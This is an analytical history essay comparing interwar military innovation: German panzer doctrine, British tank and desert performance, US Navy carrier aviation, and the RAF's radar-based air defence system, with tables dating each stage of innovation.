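Between 1919 and 1921 General Hans von Seeckt, who led what remained of the German army, assigned about 500 officers in 57 committees to study the lessons of the war. They had to report which situations nobody had foreseen, how well pre-war ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had emerged for the new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. Their work led to a 1921 regulation on combined arms, meaning infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft working together. It emphasised movement and called for junior officers to use their initiative.

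Germany had no tanks to experiment with, but it could practise other parts of the method. In January 1922 the army tried out motor vehicles in an exercise in the Harz mountains. Seeckt approved of how the officers had run it, wrote that much about the tactical use of the vehicles was still unclear, and ordered all staffs to study the report. By 1926 the general staff had set out on paper how a motorised division and mechanised brigades would be organised. German officers trained with dummy tanks at home and with real ones at a secret school in the Soviet Union. They also followed the British trials closely. Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank officer, later acknowledged that his idea of an armoured division owed much to those trials.

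By 1932 the German army had committed itself to using tanks in mechanised forces of all arms, and its 1933 field manual kept the emphasis on combined arms. It formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions in 1935, as open rearmament began. Tank crews trained with infantry, artillery and engineers, and the divisions relied on anti-tank guns placed well forward, rather than their own tanks, to stop enemy armour. Kuo notes that these divisions had too many tanks for their infantry, though the imbalance was smaller than in the British design.

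The Polish campaign gave the Germans their first large test of the method. Afterwards the high command collected critical reports from its own units, retrained the army through the winter and converted four light divisions, which had proved too weak, into panzer divisions, bringing the total to ten. Erwin Rommel, an infantryman until the end of 1939, took command of one of them and led it with great success in May 1940. Murray takes Rommel's quick conversion as evidence that panzer tactics fitted ideas German officers already shared. The French spent the eight months between the Polish campaign and the German attack in May trying to create armoured divisions almost from nothing.

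### What the Germans knew before May 1940

Historians disagree about how complete the German concept was when the campaign began. British and French officers believed they had met a revolutionary way of war, soon known as blitzkrieg, or lightning war. Murray says few German officers would have agreed, because their methods had developed gradually since 1919. Kuo follows the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser in calling the fully mechanised blitzkrieg a myth. Most of the German army moved on foot, by horse and by rail. Tuck (2023) notes that it used more horses than the British army had in the First World War.

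The Germans had described a mechanised formation of all arms by 1926, and they used panzer divisions in Poland much as their doctrine required. But they had not agreed on what several panzer divisions could achieve together. The first plans for the attack in the west put the main effort in Belgium. General Erich von Manstein argued for a thrust through the Ardennes forest during the winter of 1939–40, and the high command accepted the idea only in February. Even then, senior commanders repeatedly ordered the tanks to halt during the advance so that the infantry could catch up. Guderian pressed on, and the drive to the English Channel succeeded beyond what most of his superiors had expected.

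The success also depended on older methods. Rifle regiments with artillery support made the crucial crossing of the river Meuse, and ordinary infantry divisions kept the French command's attention on Belgium. A single campaign with so many causes is weak evidence for any one theory of tank warfare.

Germany's search ended in 1926 if the concept is the panzer division. The equipment was not yet mature, so finding the idea sooner would have saved Germany no time. If the concept is the deep, independent drive by massed armour, search lasted until 1940, longer than any other stage. The 1940 date is more useful for explaining how Germany won so quickly, but the 1926 date is better for comparing the three armies, because by then the Germans had a workable answer that the British and French high commands lacked.

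### Whether innovation made the British army worse

Kuo argues that the British army fought badly in North Africa because it had innovated. He thinks the army was so overstretched that it interpreted weak evidence generously and took the risk of relying on tanks alone. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, applies his theory of harmful innovation to three sets of cases, including American strategic air forces after 1945.

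The British suffered a series of defeats in the desert from early 1941 to June 1942, even though conditions there should have favoured them. It was the open country their theorists had imagined, Hobart had trained troops there, and they began almost every battle with more tanks, guns and infantry. Rommel, who commanded the German forces, drew British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns and saved his own armour for easier targets such as supply columns. Artillery could have suppressed those guns, but British armoured divisions left much of their artillery and infantry in the rear and had no standard technique for supporting fast tanks. In Operation Crusader, in November and December 1941, the British relieved the besieged port of Tobruk through overwhelming numbers, but lost a great many tanks.

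British performance improved from July 1942 as the army brought back the methods of 1918. At Alam Halfa, at the end of August, the British kept their tanks and anti-tank guns concealed until the Germans were within 300 yards, then added the fire of more than 100 field guns. They spent almost two months retraining before they attacked at El Alamein in October. The opening bombardment there destroyed up to half the enemy's anti-tank guns, and the infantry advanced behind a moving wall of shellfire. General Bernard Montgomery had told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110.

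The British recovery began in July, before Montgomery took command, so his leadership does not explain how it started. By October the British had American Sherman tanks and many more of the powerful 6-pounder anti-tank guns, while Rommel was short of fuel. These advantages probably explain part of the victory at El Alamein, but not why the British lost so many tanks in Crusader, when they already had far more tanks than Rommel.

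RAND blames the culture of the British regiments, which it calls anti-intellectual and slow to learn from experience. Kuo replies that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanisation, and that most cavalry officers tried to make it work once it was decided. The two explanations are compatible. RAND traces the all-tank theory to Fuller, so culture may explain why the army kept this bad idea, but not where the idea came from. Kuo has a stronger reply to those who blame lack of money, which is that German officers had even less experience with real tanks for most of the period.

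The comparison with Germany also shows the weakest part of Kuo's theory. He considers Germany's gap between tasks and resources milder than Britain's, but in the 1920s the German army had only 100,000 men and no tanks to face France and Poland. Its officers considered radical schemes too. They abandoned the idea of a small, mobile professional army after a crisis in 1923 convinced them its assumptions were wrong, and they dropped a plan for guerrilla war after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. The more important difference from Britain may be that the Germans abandoned ideas that failed their tests.

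Kuo's warning that faster adoption can spread a bad idea therefore needs some adjustment, because slow adoption can spread one too. British adoption took more than a decade, but it began before the trials had settled anything and continued when they went badly. Lack of money may even have limited the damage, because a richer army would have formed more all-tank brigades and had more to unlearn.

### Dating the stages

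The British case involves two rounds of search, because the methods that worked in late 1942 differed from those the army had adopted in the 1930s. A fair reading of the 1934 trial could have started the second round seven years earlier. The French cavalry formed its mechanised divisions sooner than the rest of the army, so the dates for France refer only to independent divisions of heavy tanks. The French delay most likely arose at the adoption stage, because the high command decided which trials took place and which officers could publish.

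| Army and stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: search | 1918; again 1941 | 1920; again 1942 | Validation, fielding (second round) | No |
| Britain: validation | 1927 | 1942 | Search (second round), adoption, fielding | Yes |
| Britain: adoption | 1926 | 1939 | Validation, fielding | No |
| Britain: fielding | 1933 | 1942 | All other stages | No |
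| France: search | 1918 | Early 1920s | None | No |
| France: validation | 1933 | 1939 | Adoption | Partly |
| France: adoption | 1920s | Unfinished in 1940 | Validation, fielding | Yes |
| France: fielding | 1939 | Unfinished in 1940 | Adoption | Only after September 1939 |
| Germany: search | 1919 | 1926 or 1940 | Validation; all stages if it ended in 1940 | Only if it ended in 1940 |
| Germany: validation | 1922 | 1939 | All other stages | No |
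| Germany: adoption | 1926 | 1935 | Validation | No |
| Germany: fielding | 1935 | 1940 | Validation | Yes, if search ended in 1926 |

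## Aircraft carriers in the US Navy, 1919–1944

Like the German army with its panzer divisions, the US Navy worked out how to use aircraft carriers before it had the equipment. By 1925 officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, had concluded that a fleet should strike first, with as many aircraft as possible, at the flight decks of the enemy's carriers. The navy then had one small experimental carrier with eight aircraft. In June 1944, in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, 15 American carriers with about 900 aircraft destroyed most of Japan's carrier air force. The navy spent far more of those 19 years waiting for engines, ships, money and pilots than dealing with admirals who resisted carriers.

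### From spotting shells to striking carriers

After the First World War, the navy valued aircraft mainly as spotters, which watched where a battleship's shells fell and reported corrections. Schornstheimer (1921), in *Mother to the Seaplanes*, put the resulting improvement in gunnery at 30 to 40 per cent. Spotters also let a fleet hit enemy ships at ranges where an enemy without spotters could not return fire effectively.

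Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, uses the War College's records to show how officers moved from using aircraft to spot for battleship guns to using them to attack enemy carriers. If spotters could decide a gun battle, each fleet needed fighters to protect its own and drive off the enemy's. Fighters in the air were hard to find and destroy, but they needed a flight deck to land on, and a few bombs could wreck one. Officers still wanted control of the air in order to help the battleships win, and the surest way to get it was therefore to bomb the enemy's flight decks first. In 1925 the College advised the navy that players in its war games had nearly always gained control of the air by destroying the decks of enemy carriers.

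### What the war games showed

William Sims, who had brought continuous-aim gunnery to the US Navy, returned to the War College as its president in 1919 and soon ordered rules for simulating aircraft. By 1923 these covered take-off intervals, the accuracy of bombs and the damage they did. The navy had little experience to base them on, since no aircraft landed on its first carrier, the converted coal ship USS Langley, until October 1922.

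In a war game in early 1924, an American fleet escorted a convoy from Guam to the Philippines against Japanese opposition. Each side had one carrier, and the Americans had another 62 fighters on tankers and battleships. Japanese bombers attacked repeatedly but never hit the American carrier. The Americans dropped 66 bombs at the Japanese carrier. Eight hit, demolishing its deck and forcing its airborne planes to ditch. But the Americans lost 17 fighters, which ran out of fuel because their carrier could not take them aboard fast enough.

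The class of 1925 played a war game that set two large American carriers against six smaller British ones. Each side had about the same number of aircraft. The Americans wrecked the flight decks of four British carriers and lost both of their own. The two remaining British carriers then gave their fleet control of the air, and with it the advantage in long-range gunnery.

Under the 1923 rules, two 100-pound bombs destroyed a flight deck, and only a shipyard could repair it. If each bomb has a chance p of hitting, the chance that n bombs score at least two hits is:

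1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

In the 1924 game, about 12 per cent of the bombs dropped on the Japanese carrier hit. At that rate, six bombs have a 16 per cent chance of wrecking a deck, 18 have a 65 per cent chance and 36 have a 94 per cent chance. Going from six bombs to 18 therefore makes wrecking the deck about four times as likely. A carrier with a wrecked deck cannot launch a second wave. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) calls a concentrated attack of this kind a "pulse" of striking power.

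The games showed what would follow if flight decks were fragile, but not how fragile real decks were. Ernest King, then head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, pointed out in 1935 that aircraft were the only naval weapon that war had not really tested, so the games' rules still rested partly on opinion. The games were therefore more useful for producing the idea than for validating it.

### Reeves and the flight deck of the Langley

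Captain Joseph Reeves almost certainly commanded the American aircraft in the 1924 game, and he later ran the College's tactics department. In September 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, most of which were on the Langley. That November he told the ship's pilots that he would increase the number of aircraft she carried from eight to 14, and then go higher.

Landing was the bottleneck because the crew had to take each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one could come in. Reeves had them push it forward instead and park it near the bow, behind a wire barrier that would stop any plane that missed the arresting wires. Once all the aircraft were aboard, the crew rolled them back to the stern for the next launch. In December 1925, without a barrier, landing and stowing ten aircraft on the Langley took 35 minutes, or 3.5 minutes each. By August 1926, with a barrier, the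 time was down to 90 seconds each, and Reeves expected to operate 28 aircraft.

The landing interval limits the size of a strike because aircraft return short of fuel. If they have enough for another half an hour, a carrier that needs three and a half minutes for each landing can recover eight or nine before the rest run out. At 90 seconds per landing it can recover 20, and at the 30 seconds that the War College's rules allowed by 1933, it can recover 60.

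Launching also became faster, from one torpedo bomber every two minutes, the normal interval under the 1925 rules, to one every 15 seconds by 1929. The new routine was more dangerous, and the pilots disliked taking greater risks on the orders of a man who was not a pilot. But it needed little new equipment, and it let American carriers hold many more aircraft than foreign ships, whose navies based capacity on what fitted in the hangar.

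Friedman credits the games with Reeves's changes. The timing fits, and the 1924 game had exposed the landing problem. But there is no record of what Reeves thought of the games, and his student thesis at the College was about battleship guns.

### The raid on the Panama Canal

The navy tested massed air attack at full scale in its annual exercise in January 1929. Admiral William Pratt's Black force had to disable the Panama Canal while a Blue force defended it. Each side had one of the navy's two new carriers, Saratoga for Black and Lexington for Blue. Each ship could carry more than 80 aircraft and steam at 33 knots.

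Saratoga went ahead of the fleet partly because money was short. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, Pratt wanted to approach by way of the Galapagos Islands but did not have enough fuel to take all his destroyers that way. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, suggested sending only Saratoga and one cruiser. At 5.48 a.m. on 26 January, 140 miles from the canal, Saratoga began launching 70 aircraft. They took the defenders by surprise and reached two sets of locks at about seven. None were lost to enemy action, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender. The umpires ruled that the raid had put the canal out of use.

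The carriers themselves did less well. After the launch, Blue battleships came upon Saratoga in fog and "sank" her, and a submarine soon "sank" her again. The day before, Lexington had been launching aircraft when Black battleships emerged from a squall and opened fire. She should have counted as sunk, but the umpires ruled her only damaged so that she could stay in the exercise.

The fleet's commander, Admiral Henry Wiley, complained about the danger to the carriers, while Pratt thought disabling the canal was worth losing one. The exercise could not settle their dispute. It proved that a carrier could bring a large force of aircraft to a chosen target unseen, but the umpires had to assume what the bombs would do to the locks. They also could not know how many of the attacking aircraft would have been shot down by anti-aircraft guns and fighters in a real battle. In the early 1930s the War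 College's president, Harris Laning, still listed anti-aircraft fire and combat between aircraft as the two great unknowns.

A fair sceptic in 1929 could therefore accept that carriers were excellent raiders but still doubt that they could defeat a fleet. Combat in 1942 removed that doubt. At Midway in June, three American carriers sank all four Japanese carriers, which together had about as many aircraft as the American three. Japanese defences destroyed most of the slow American torpedo bombers, but dive bombers got through and did more damage than the College's rules had allowed for.

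### Moffett's bureau and the aviators' careers

Adoption had begun well before the Panama raid. The navy created the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 under Rear Admiral William Moffett, who argued for taking as many aircraft to sea as possible. According to Hone and colleagues, the bureau wrote the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget, trained the pilots and had some influence over their promotion. Supporters of naval aviation therefore controlled money and posts from the start, an advantage Sims had lacked in his gunnery campaign.

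In June 1926 Congress required captains of carriers and seaplane tenders to be qualified aviators or aviation observers, and reserved command of air stations and flying units for aviators. A young pilot could now hope to command a major warship without giving up flying. The same law authorised 1,000 aircraft over five years.

The law also encouraged older officers to retrain. Reeves had taken the observers' course at 52, a year before the law. Others followed because retraining opened important commands to them. Friedman recounts in a Hoover Institution essay that William Halsey arrived at the War College as a destroyer specialist and left wanting to learn to fly. The navy therefore did not have to wait for its first pilots to become admirals, which sets the pace of innovation in Rosen's theory. But some of those pilots were very senior by 1944. Marc Mitscher, who qualified in 1916, commanded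 the carriers in the Philippine Sea as a vice admiral.

Doctrine changed last. Until the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy officially regarded the battleship as the core of the fleet. After an exercise in 1939, battleship officers accused King, who had commanded the carriers on their side, of fighting a "private war" against the enemy's carriers instead of helping the battleships. King replied that they would get no help from the air unless he dealt with those carriers first. *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* (Hone, 2013) rejects as a myth the idea that existing doctrine let the navy simply substitute carriers for its damaged battleships. The Pacific Fleet did not issue common doctrine for task forces with several carriers until June 1943.

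### Waiting for better aircraft

For most of the 1920s and 1930s, carrier aircraft could not do what the concept required. The War College's 1923 rules gave a torpedo bomber a speed of 95 knots. From 1926 the navy practised dive-bombing, which was far more accurate than level bombing, but the fighters it first used could carry only light bombs. These could wreck a flight deck but do little harm to a battleship, so officers in 1930 still had good reason to trust battleships.

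The Bureau of Aeronautics encouraged the development of more powerful engines and then held competitions for aircraft designed around them. The Devastator torpedo bomber, designed in 1934, could carry its torpedo 700 miles. The Avenger, designed five years later, could carry a heavier load 1,200 miles. A new dive bomber that the bureau asked for in 1934 reached squadrons in April 1938. An improved version became the Dauntless, the type that sank the Japanese carriers at Midway.

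Fighters caused more argument because in the mid-1930s they were hardly faster than the bombers they were supposed to shoot down. Reeves, who commanded the whole fleet by 1936, demanded aircraft that could fight other aircraft. Mitscher, then at the bureau, suggested removing one fighter squadron from each carrier until the argument was settled. They disagreed about what to do until better engines arrived, but neither man was resisting carrier aviation.

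Even in the spring of 1941, no navy knew how to protect a carrier from a well-executed air attack. The British had made the most progress, using radar in the Mediterranean to detect Italian aircraft and specially trained officers to direct fighters towards them. American observers reported on this method, and Halsey tested it aboard the carrier Yorktown in July and August 1941. Hone and colleagues judge that the method had become very effective by the summer of 1944.

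Carrier aviation therefore matured between 1938, when modern dive bombers entered service, and 1941, when radar made it possible to defend the ships. The innovation lag to 1944 was three to six years if measured from those dates, or 19 years if measured from the War College's 1925 conclusion. The longer figure includes more than a decade in which engineers were still producing the necessary aircraft.

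### Building the ships and training the pilots

The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed the navy to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which were much larger than any it would otherwise have built. But the treaty left only 69,000 tons for all later carriers. A shortage of money delayed the completion of Lexington and Saratoga until late 1927.

The War College advised using the remaining tonnage for many small carriers, because its games rewarded having the most aircraft and launching them quickly. The navy followed this approach with the 13,800-ton Ranger, which it designed before it had any experience with the two big ships. Her top speed was only 29.6 knots, and she was too small for the torpedo planes that the big ships carried. The Panama raid suggested that carriers working on their own needed high speed, and by 1931 the navy no longer wanted more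 ships like her. Partly because of the games, it had used a fifth of its remaining tonnage on a carrier that never fought in the Pacific.

Yorktown and Enterprise, of about 20,000 tons each, were much better. Their light wooden flight decks were easier to patch than steel ones, so their crews could often repair bomb damage at sea. The two ships became the model for the larger Essex class, the standard American fleet carrier of the war. The first Essex-class carrier joined the navy on 31 December 1942.

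In 1931 the Bureau of Aeronautics estimated that a war would require at least 14 ships with flight decks. In 1939 the navy had five first-line carriers. By the end of the war American shipyards had built 17 large carriers, eight light ones and 77 small escort carriers. Hone and colleagues also give figures for the growth in aircraft and pilots.

| | 1937 | 1941 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 972 | 1,774 | 29,125 |
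| Navy pilots | 1,260 | 4,112 | 49,819 |
| Marine Corps pilots | 142 | 480 | 10,276 |

Between 1937 and 1941 the number of the navy's combat aircraft less than doubled, but its training aircraft increased ninefold, from 161 to 1,444. The navy was expanding its capacity to train pilots before it had the combat aircraft for them to fly. Its war games had shown that a Pacific campaign would use up aircraft and crews very quickly. Japan began the war with excellent carrier pilots but had not prepared to replace them in large numbers.

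The war sped up production much more than design. In peacetime, a new attack aircraft took about three years to get from a design competition to operational service, and the bureau largely failed to shorten that during the war. Requirements changed while engineers were still working on prototypes, so manufacturers mostly improved the types they were already building.

### Why the Royal Navy lost its lead

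In 1918 the Royal Navy had the world's most advanced carriers, and for most of the next 20 years it had more carrier tonnage than the US Navy. But it operated far fewer aircraft. It did not adopt Reeves's deck park, and until the late 1930s the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft and competed with it for money. The market was so small that manufacturers had little reason to develop high-performance naval planes. British officers also learned less about carriers. In the 1930s, students at the Royal Naval College heard a single lecture on naval aviation.

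Some of the difference was a reasonable response to geography. The British expected to fight in European waters, within reach of land-based bombers, so they armoured their hangars, which meant carrying fewer aircraft. The armour made their ships harder to damage with small bombs, but a heavy bomb that got through could put one in a shipyard for months.

### How much delay resistance caused

The clearest case of institutional resistance came after 1936, when a new treaty removed the limits on total tonnage. The navy's programme for 1938 included one more carrier, and the next two programmes included none. In July 1938 the navy's senior advisory board ranked a new carrier last of five design projects and a 45,000-ton battleship first. The War College, which might have objected, had lost its advisory role in 1934.

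The navy was slow to order more carriers partly because of prejudice, but also because board members feared that land-based aircraft were improving faster than carrier aircraft. The law also favoured replacing old ships, and the navy had old battleships but no old carriers. Resistance delayed new carriers by at most about two years, from 1938 to 1940. Two more large carriers would have been extremely valuable in late 1942, after Japan had sunk four, but they would not have produced the fleet of 1944, which also depended on tens of thousands of new pilots. Conservative use of the Langley before Reeves took over may have added another year's delay, but no suitable aircraft existed then.

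Shortages of ships, good aircraft and trained crews account for most of the remaining delay, and having the idea earlier would not have shortened any of them. The navy did not get its first fast carriers until late 1927, and its aircraft were not good enough until at least 1938. Murray dates its full-scale rearmament only from 1938, and building the ships and training the crews then took until 1944.

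| Stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1919 | 1925 (attack); 1941 (defence) | All other stages | No |
| Validation | 1924 | 1942 | All other stages | No |
| Adoption | 1921 | 1943 | All other stages | Partly, from 1938 to 1940 |
| Fielding | 1927 | 1944 | All other stages | Yes |

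## British air defence, 1934–1940

In the summer and autumn of 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) stopped Germany from winning the daytime control of the sky over southern England that it needed for an invasion. British fighter pilots relied on radar, which locates aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, and on a network of control rooms that turned radar reports into orders. Neither the radar nor the method of using it existed at the end of 1934. Officers and scientists produced both in less than six years, without computers, because they worked on several stages at once and began their most important trials before they had any radar to use.

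### How the system worked

Historians call the network the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command from July 1936 to November 1940. In *The Battle of Britain* (1946), Dowding described each part. Large radar stations along the coast, on average about 30 miles apart, detected aircraft at an average range of 80 miles. They missed anything below 1,000 feet, so from November 1939 the RAF added smaller stations to cover low altitudes. Once raiders crossed the coast, ground spotters from the Observer Corps tracked them by sight and sound.

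Radar operators telephoned their readings to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory, near London. Staff there had to combine reports that often disagreed. According to the RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, an official history, a station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but an error in direction could put the aircraft 10 or 20 miles out of place. The filterers therefore relied on distances. If two stations on a straight coast are d miles apart and measure distances r₁ and r₂, the aircraft is x miles along the coast from the first station and y miles out to sea:

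x = (r₁² − r₂² + d²) / 2d

y = √(r₁² − x²)

If two stations are 30 miles apart and measure distances of 60 and 50 miles to an aircraft, it is about 33 miles along the coast from the first station and 50 miles out. If the first reading is a mile too long, the calculated position moves by only about two miles. The filterers worked out the position on a map by finding where two arcs crossed.

The filter room sent the resulting tracks to operations rooms at three levels. Fighter Command identified each raid and, in doubtful cases, decided which regional group should deal with it. The group commander chose which sector would meet the raid and with how many fighters. The sector commander directed the pilots by radio. He also had to know where his own fighters were, so selected aircraft automatically transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it.

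Fighters needed early warning to get into position in time. Invention and Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* puts the bombers' run to London at 20 to 25 minutes, while the defenders needed at least seven minutes to take off and another ten to climb. A German Heinkel 111 bomber cruised at 214 miles an hour, so 80 miles of radar cover added about 22 minutes of warning. Most fighters could wait on the ground until a raid appeared, which spared pilots and engines constant patrols.

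### Daventry and Biggin Hill

In 1928 a committee of scientific advisers to the armed forces reported that listening for engines was the only method with any hope of detecting aircraft. In late 1934 the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, set up a new committee under Henry Tizard, rector of Imperial College in London. It consulted Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, about whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. He replied that it could not, but that reflected radio waves might show where the aircraft was.

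Officials proposed a £10,000 grant, but only if a demonstration succeeded, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt's receiver detected a bomber flying near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry. In May he and nine staff began work at Orfordness, a disused airfield on the Suffolk coast, and by the end of July they could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away.

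But nobody knew whether a controller on the ground could use such reports to direct a fighter to a moving bomber. Tizard saw no need to wait for the radar before testing this, and in July 1936 he obtained approval for trials, according to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. Tizard wanted to know how long an interception would take if the defenders learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. The trials began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent.

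The controllers needed only a substitute for the radar report. At first the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height and from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. Once the bomber crews could turn as they liked, the controllers had to keep working out new courses, and some interceptions failed.

The officers considered automatic calculating equipment but decided that a practised eye was better. Tizard gave them a rule of thumb, later known as the "Tizzy angle". Suppose the bomber and the fighter are D miles apart and fly at the same speed v, and the bomber's track makes an angle θ with the line between them. If the fighter sets off at the same angle from the other end of the line, the two tracks form an isosceles triangle and the aircraft meet at its tip after a time t:

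t = D / (2v cos θ)

If the fighter and bomber start 40 miles apart, both fly at 200 miles an hour and the angle is 30 degrees, they meet after about seven minutes. Whenever the bomber turned, the controller judged a new angle and radioed a new course. A faster fighter would reach the meeting point early, which was better than arriving late.

By April 1937 the controllers had guided fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 85 per cent of 20 trials, although the bomber was changing height, speed and course. They had not yet used radar but hoped to have their first station in July.

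The Biggin Hill trials showed what the rest of the system would need, though they could not show whether radar would supply good enough positions. Operations rooms needed proper plotting tables, and controllers needed frequent fixes on their own fighters, because errors in estimating a fighter's position from its speed and course grew with every turn. The trials also exposed faults in the direction-finding equipment in time to correct them. Unlike the US Navy's dry-land test of continuous aim, they included the problem the method had to solve, steering one aircraft to another, and left out only the radar.

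### What the exercises exposed

The RAF's annual air exercises tested the flow of reports from the radar stations. Watson-Watt's team, which had moved to Bawdsey Manor in Suffolk, took part from 1936. An early device for passing on the results was so unreliable that the staff switched to the telephone, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group to work on reporting, and it developed the filter room with the RAF.

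Five radar stations were ready for the exercise of August 1938. A small team from Bawdsey under E. C. Williams used test flights to work out each station's errors, and found that the best basic way to fix a position was to cross the distances measured by two stations. It also found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the radar better than the scientists did. A second team, under G. A. Roberts, watched controllers in the groups' operations rooms. Roberts found that staff could lose track of a raid when it passed from one area to the next, so each raid needed a permanent label. The RAF adopted most of his team's recommendations at once.

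A. P. Rowe, a senior scientist at Bawdsey, apparently coined the term "operational research" for this kind of scientific study of how a force uses its equipment. In the summer of 1939 RAF staff ran the filter room in a major exercise for the first time, and Dowding reported that they normally tracked and intercepted daylight raids easily. He found Williams's team so useful that he asked for a permanent section of scientists at his headquarters.

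From October 1939 the section analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. It persuaded Fighter Command to shut down each radar station for an hour of maintenance a day, because this interrupted cover less than the breakdowns it prevented. The first filterers were sergeants and corporals who lacked the authority to deal with the stations, so in early 1940 the section recommended that officers do the filtering. The RAF's selection centre then looked for candidates among stockbrokers, who proved able but unsuited to the work, and the scientists had to devise a better selection test.

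### Why adoption was quick

Germany was an obvious threat, especially after Hitler told the British foreign secretary in spring 1935 that his air force had reached parity with Britain's. Tizard also sat on the committee under the air minister that coordinated air defence, so he could put his proposals directly to people with power over funding.

The RAF's leaders had long preferred bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* credits Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence spending from March 1936, with buying more fighters than the RAF had requested. Fighters were cheaper and easier to build than bombers. Inskip's decision supports Posen's case for civilian intervention, but the RAF also had strong supporters of air defence. Dowding was in charge of RAF research when he backed the Daventry trial, and the next year he took command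 of the force that would use radar. Radar also suited the existing organisation. London's defenders had used spotters, telephones and a plotting table since the First World War, and could add radar without giving up an established way of fighting.

Dowding had less control over the system than its name suggests. He admitted that his authority over where to place anti-aircraft guns was mostly theoretical. Campbell argues that other officers deserve more credit, above all Sholto Douglas, who organised the Biggin Hill trials for the Air Ministry. She is Douglas's daughter, but the letters she cites support her. In December 1937 Dowding complained that he had learned of the next trials by chance, and an official replied that Biggin Hill's commander had drawn up the programme. The trials continued despite such quarrels, largely because senior officers left the men at Biggin Hill to work out the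 problems themselves.

### Stations, aircraft and people

After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Air Ministry set April 1939 as the deadline for completing the radar chain. Staff moved the filter room from Bawdsey to Bentley Priory in less than six weeks. Supplying aircraft and pilots took much longer. When war began, factories were producing about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day, and Dowding had the equivalent of 34 fighter squadrons, although the air staff thought 52 necessary. In ten days of May 1940, the RAF lost 250 Hurricanes in the fighting on the Continent, about four months' output at the earlier rate.

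Production rose sharply that summer, and the main shortage became trained pilots. Dowding called the training system the bottleneck. A pilot needed about a year's training before he could fight, and squadrons in heavy combat needed about ten times as many replacements as in quiet periods. If the schools trained enough pilots for a battle in advance, the pilots would get too little flying to stay in practice until it began. By September 1940 Dowding was taking experienced pilots from squadrons outside the south-east, leaving each with only five or six.

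The control system was also unfinished. Squadrons with new radios could not talk to ground stations that still had the old type, and the RAF did not open a school for controllers until November 1940. A radar report took about 90 seconds to reach the group and sector tables, and in that time a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covered six miles. Estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent.

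Mass raids sometimes overloaded the reporting system. The scientists recommended moving the filtering to the groups, and the air staff agreed, but Dowding thought the change extravagant. According to a despatch in The Gazette, the RAF didn't finish the move until September 1941 because the telephone lines needed work.

### The failure at night

Watson-Watt had warned Tizard's committee in February 1936 that if the defences succeeded by day, the enemy would turn to attacking at night. The Biggin Hill results convinced Tizard that controllers could not guide fighters to scattered bombers in the dark, according to Purbeck Radar. In daylight a pilot could usually find a bomber from three miles away. At night he had to come within 100 or 200 yards, so guidance had to be at least 26 times more accurate than the trials had required.

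Tizard therefore pressed for a radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. Bournemouth University's *The Magnetron* records a trial in September 1937 in which such a set detected the battleship HMS Rodney in very bad weather. But no fighter shot down a bomber using airborne radar until July 1940. That September, German aircraft flew an estimated 6,135 night sorties, and British fighters destroyed four bombers. During the raid on Coventry on 14 November, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties and shot down no aircraft. Douglas took over from Dowding that month, and in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) he called the night bomber the most urgent problem the defences then faced.

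By then the RAF had a workable idea for night interception. Ground radar that covered inland areas would guide the fighter close to the bomber, and the fighter's own radar would guide it the rest of the way. But the ground sets arrived only as Dowding was leaving, and the new Beaufighter aircraft and their radars kept breaking down. Tizard blamed poor training, maintenance and engineering rather than science. Officers had also been reluctant to run night trials in 1937, and starting them earlier might have revealed the need for inland radar sooner. The equipment for night interception was not yet mature in 1940, so its innovation lag had hardly begun.

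### How much time the overlap saved

The dates for daytime defence are approximate. Search ran from December 1934 until the filter room took shape, around the end of 1937. Validation, adoption and fielding began in July 1936, when Tizard obtained approval for the trials, the RAF founded Fighter Command and planning for the radar chain began. Validation ended with the exercise of August 1939. Adoption ended around February 1940, when filterers were becoming officers and the RAF took over from the scientists in training plotters. Fielding ended when the Battle of Britain began in July 1940. In the table, a month in which four stages were running counts as four stage-months.

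| Period | Stages under way | Months | Stage-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1934 to July 1936 | Search | 19 | 19 |
| July 1936 to December 1937 | All four | 17 | 68 |
| December 1937 to August 1939 | Validation, adoption, fielding | 20 | 60 |
| August 1939 to February 1940 | Adoption, fielding | 6 | 12 |
| February to July 1940 | Fielding | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 67 | 164 |

The stages add up to 164 months (13.7 years), but they overlapped by 97 months, so only 67 months (about five and a half years) passed. The 97-month figure exaggerates the time saved, because a stage takes longer when it depends on results from others that are still under way. Adoption would have taken less than three and a half years if the radar and the method had been complete when it began.

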